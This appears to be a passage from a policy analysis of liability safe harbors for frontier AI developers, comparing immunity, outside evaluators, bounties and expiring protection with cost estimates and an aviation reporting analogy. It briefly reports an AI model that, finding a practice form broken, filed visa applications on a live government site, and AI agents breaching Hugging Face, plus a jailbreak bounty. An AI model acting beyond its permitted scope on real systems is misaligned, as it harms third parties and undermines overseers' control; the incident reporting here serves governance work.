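A developer with a complete compliance defense pays nothing if it doesn't search for dangers. If it searches and finds one, it may have to pay for safeguards and for the harm they fail to prevent, at an expected cost of $1.9 million. Immunity for reported dangers removes the payment for harm and reduces the expected cost to $0.8 million. If the government also paid for the safeguards, the cost would fall to zero. It can never fall below zero, so immunity alone gives the developer no reason to start searching.

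Immunity does more to encourage searching where developers are liable but victims struggle to prove their cases. If victims have a one-in-ten chance of winning without the developer's records and always win with them, a strictly liable developer expects to lose $0.8 million by searching. Immunity for reported dangers would make the search worth $0.2 million. That would justify rereading old test logs, but not a $5 million search.

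Aviation has used this kind of bargain for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

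The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which can't punish them, began running the program in 1976. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, can send NASA a report within ten days. NASA removes identifying details and shares the lessons. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still put the violation on record, but it waives the fine or suspension. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years.

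The aviation reporting program rewards disclosure more than search. A pilot who has had a near miss usually knows about it already, and the penalty waiver is valuable because a controller may have seen the same mistake on radar. A developer may have to spend millions of dollars to learn that its model has a dangerous capability, and if it doesn't look, nobody else may have evidence of the capability either. Pilots also have a strong reason to avoid crashes regardless of the law. Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI developers, because there are so few leading ones that a useful description of a fault might identify the company.

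Aviation also has a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, that investigates accidents and can demand evidence. AI has no real equivalent. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents or that independent investigators examine them. California officials said that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

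### The White House's offer of leniency

The Trump administration has reportedly moved toward rewarding AI companies that report incidents. At a White House meeting on November 12, 2026, officials from its AI task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months, and possibly longer, so that companies would report critical incidents. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) attributes this account to an unnamed official, who said the old standards for acting on cyber incidents might discourage companies from sharing important information. A month earlier, the task force had threatened developers that failed to report incidents.

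Accounts differ on whom the offer would protect. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes a newsletter from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The newsletter describes relief for companies that are affected by AI-driven cyberattacks and report voluntarily and in good faith. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relying on Reuters, describes a discussion about operators in fields such as banking and energy, and says the discussion produced no adopted rule or new legal protection.

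If the offer covers only the victims of attacks, it does little to change developers' incentives. If it covers developers, it could make them more willing to report incidents. But like EPA's policy, it would leave them open to injury claims, and it applies only to incidents a company has already noticed.

Some companies report incidents without a promise of leniency. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic told the government in October that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but that form failed to load and the model found the real one. Leniency might matter more for companies that care less about appearing candid, or for incidents that caused serious damage. Experience with environmental audits suggests that leniency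 would work best if companies also expected to be caught.

### Letting outsiders search

Outside evaluators can search even if the developer has no reason to. If a public body spends $5 million on the further search, society's net gain is about $3.5 million on average, even if the developer has a complete shield. But the search achieves nothing unless the developer is obliged to act on the result.

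A public body can also justify searches that no single company would pay for. For example, a $10 million search for a danger that five developers' models share would be worth about $42 million to society.

A shielded developer that has to fix whatever outside evaluators find expects to lose $0.8 million by giving them access, so the law must require access or make it a condition of protection. Poor access can also make the search a waste of money. If evaluators could use the model only through its public interface and therefore missed half of the remaining dangers, their search would be worth $4.2 million but cost $5 million.

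Kierans and colleagues see a precedent in aviation software, where developers must keep detailed records that let authorities check their work. They argue that these requirements helped innovation by making liability more predictable. But checking software against its specification, like conducting an environmental audit, is simpler than searching for unknown capabilities.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. The agreement is part of an accord that *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes as nonbinding. Companies could choose lenient auditors, as they could with the private certifiers proposed in California.

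A public evaluator avoids that problem. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions that would evaluate models before deployment. An executive order now lets companies give the government access voluntarily. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), a bill by Senator Mark Warner would replace this with a mandatory National Security Agency review, backed by penalties.

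Public evaluators may not be independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI safety center, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A center under political pressure might be lenient with a favored company or avoid looking for dangers that would embarrass the government. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious problems persisted despite formal compliance.

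### Paying bounties for findings

A bounty pays whoever finds a danger. Software companies have long paid outsiders for security flaws, and AI developers have copied them. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten forbidden biology questions.

Prizes of that size encourage only cheap searches. A person who knows only that the model has a 2.1% chance of being dangerous would value a $25,000 prize at about $500, enough for roughly 50 attempts at the average price AISI paid in its hacking tests. To justify a $5 million search, the prize would have to be about $243 million. Small bounties can still do some good, because they attract people with unusual ideas. Someone who can try a trick in an afternoon and thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of working may find $25,000 attractive.

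A government could instead pay the developer a bounty for finding a dangerous capability. If the bounty equaled the $450 million of harm that safeguards prevent, a shielded developer would value the search at its social value, $8.5 million. But a company could then earn $450 million by building a dangerous model and discovering the danger, so bounties should go to outsiders with no financial tie to the developer.

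It may be better to make the developer pay outsiders who find dangers. Suppose the law protects a developer only if it promises $250 million to any outsider who finds a serious danger in its model, and outsiders would find half of the remaining dangers. The developer can avoid paying the bounty by finding the danger first, so further search is now worth about $2.2 million to it. The bounty works like a fine for missing a danger, except that the developer pays it before anyone gets hurt.

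Rewarding outsiders for finding dangerous capabilities works only if they have enough access to compete for the money and are protected from lawsuits by the companies they test. Someone must also decide what counts as a serious danger, settle disputes between people who report the same one, and keep the details secret. If the state pays, it needs a source of money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, but an undiscovered capability often breaks no law, so there would be no fine to share.

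### Making protection expire

Protection could also lapse after a fixed period unless the developer repeats its tests with current methods. This would keep developers from relying on a framework after it becomes outdated.

Suppose protection lasts a year, all the harm from a dangerous model would come later, and by then a new method can find 60% of the dangers that the original tests missed. A developer that lets its protection lapse expects to pay $10.3 million. If it runs the new tests, it regains protection and expects to spend only $0.5 million on safeguards. Retesting is therefore worth $9.8 million to the developer but saves society only $5.1 million. If the new tests cost $8 million, the developer would still run them, at a net loss to society of nearly $3 million.

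Expiry also doesn't encourage developers to search beyond the current methods. After passing the new tests, the model would still have a 0.8% chance of being dangerous. A search that established for certain whether it was dangerous would be worth $3.4 million to society and nothing to the shielded developer.

The length of the term is hard to set. A one-year term may be too long when companies release new models every few months. But METR's outside reviews took two or three months, so a six-month term could leave a developer waiting for its next review almost as soon as it received the last one. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices limited certificates to five years, renewable after a reassessment, but few AI models stay in use that long.

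Downloadable models need a separate rule, because retesting can't fix the copies that other people already have. The statute could require longer testing before release and then judge the developer by the testing methods available at release, although this would give up much of the benefit of expiry.

A safe harbor's protection should expire based on the developer's testing, not on whether Congress renews a law in time. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability for certain kinds of monitoring and sharing, is due to lapse on December 11, 2026. If it does, all companies will lose that protection on the same day, however careful they have been. The law firm Faegre Drinker warned in September that a lapse could change how companies decide whether to disclose vulnerabilities.

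### Combining the designs

A search requirement and partial liability work well together in a safe harbor because they affect different searches. Suppose a developer must do a further search that finds half of the remaining dangers, and then bears half of the damages from any harm. If it skips the search, it bears all of the damages. Doing the required search is worth about $7.1 million to the developer. Afterwards, the model still has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and a search for the remaining danger is worth $4.3 million to society. That search would be worth nothing to the developer if it were fully protected from liability, but is worth $1.9 million if it bears half of the damages.

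Outside evaluators could decide whether a developer has met the safe harbor's condition, and the protection could expire so that they have to check again. Bounties could reveal dangers that both the developer and the evaluators missed. Developers that had done the required search could also receive immunity for the dangers they report, so that they would not be worse off for finding one. This immunity should not be added to a complete shield, where it could at best make searching no worse for the developer than not searching.

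| Design | Value of further search to the developer | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Further search as a condition | $9.5m, if the search is worth its cost | Judge what a search would have cost and found |
| Liability for half of the damages | $3.8m | Pass a statute, and perhaps compensate victims for the rest |
| Immunity for reported dangers, with a complete shield | −$0.8m | Receive reports, protect them and check repairs |
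| Search by outsiders, with a complete shield | Still nothing, but society can gain from the outsiders' search | Pay for experts and computing, secure access and protect independence |
| $250m bounty paid by the developer | $2.2m, if outsiders would find half of the dangers | Define dangers, settle claims and protect researchers |
| Protection that expires | Nothing until expiry, then $9.8m for retesting | Keep the list of methods current and process renewals |

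Halving damages is the easiest of these designs for a government with few AI experts, because courts already calculate damages and would only have to divide by two. The other designs need a body that understands current testing methods, and few American states could easily build one alone. As with Michigan's drug defense, a single state's rule would have little effect on a developer that sells everywhere. If 3% of the harm fell in that state and every other state offered a complete shield, a developer that skipped further search would expect to pay only about $0.3 million.
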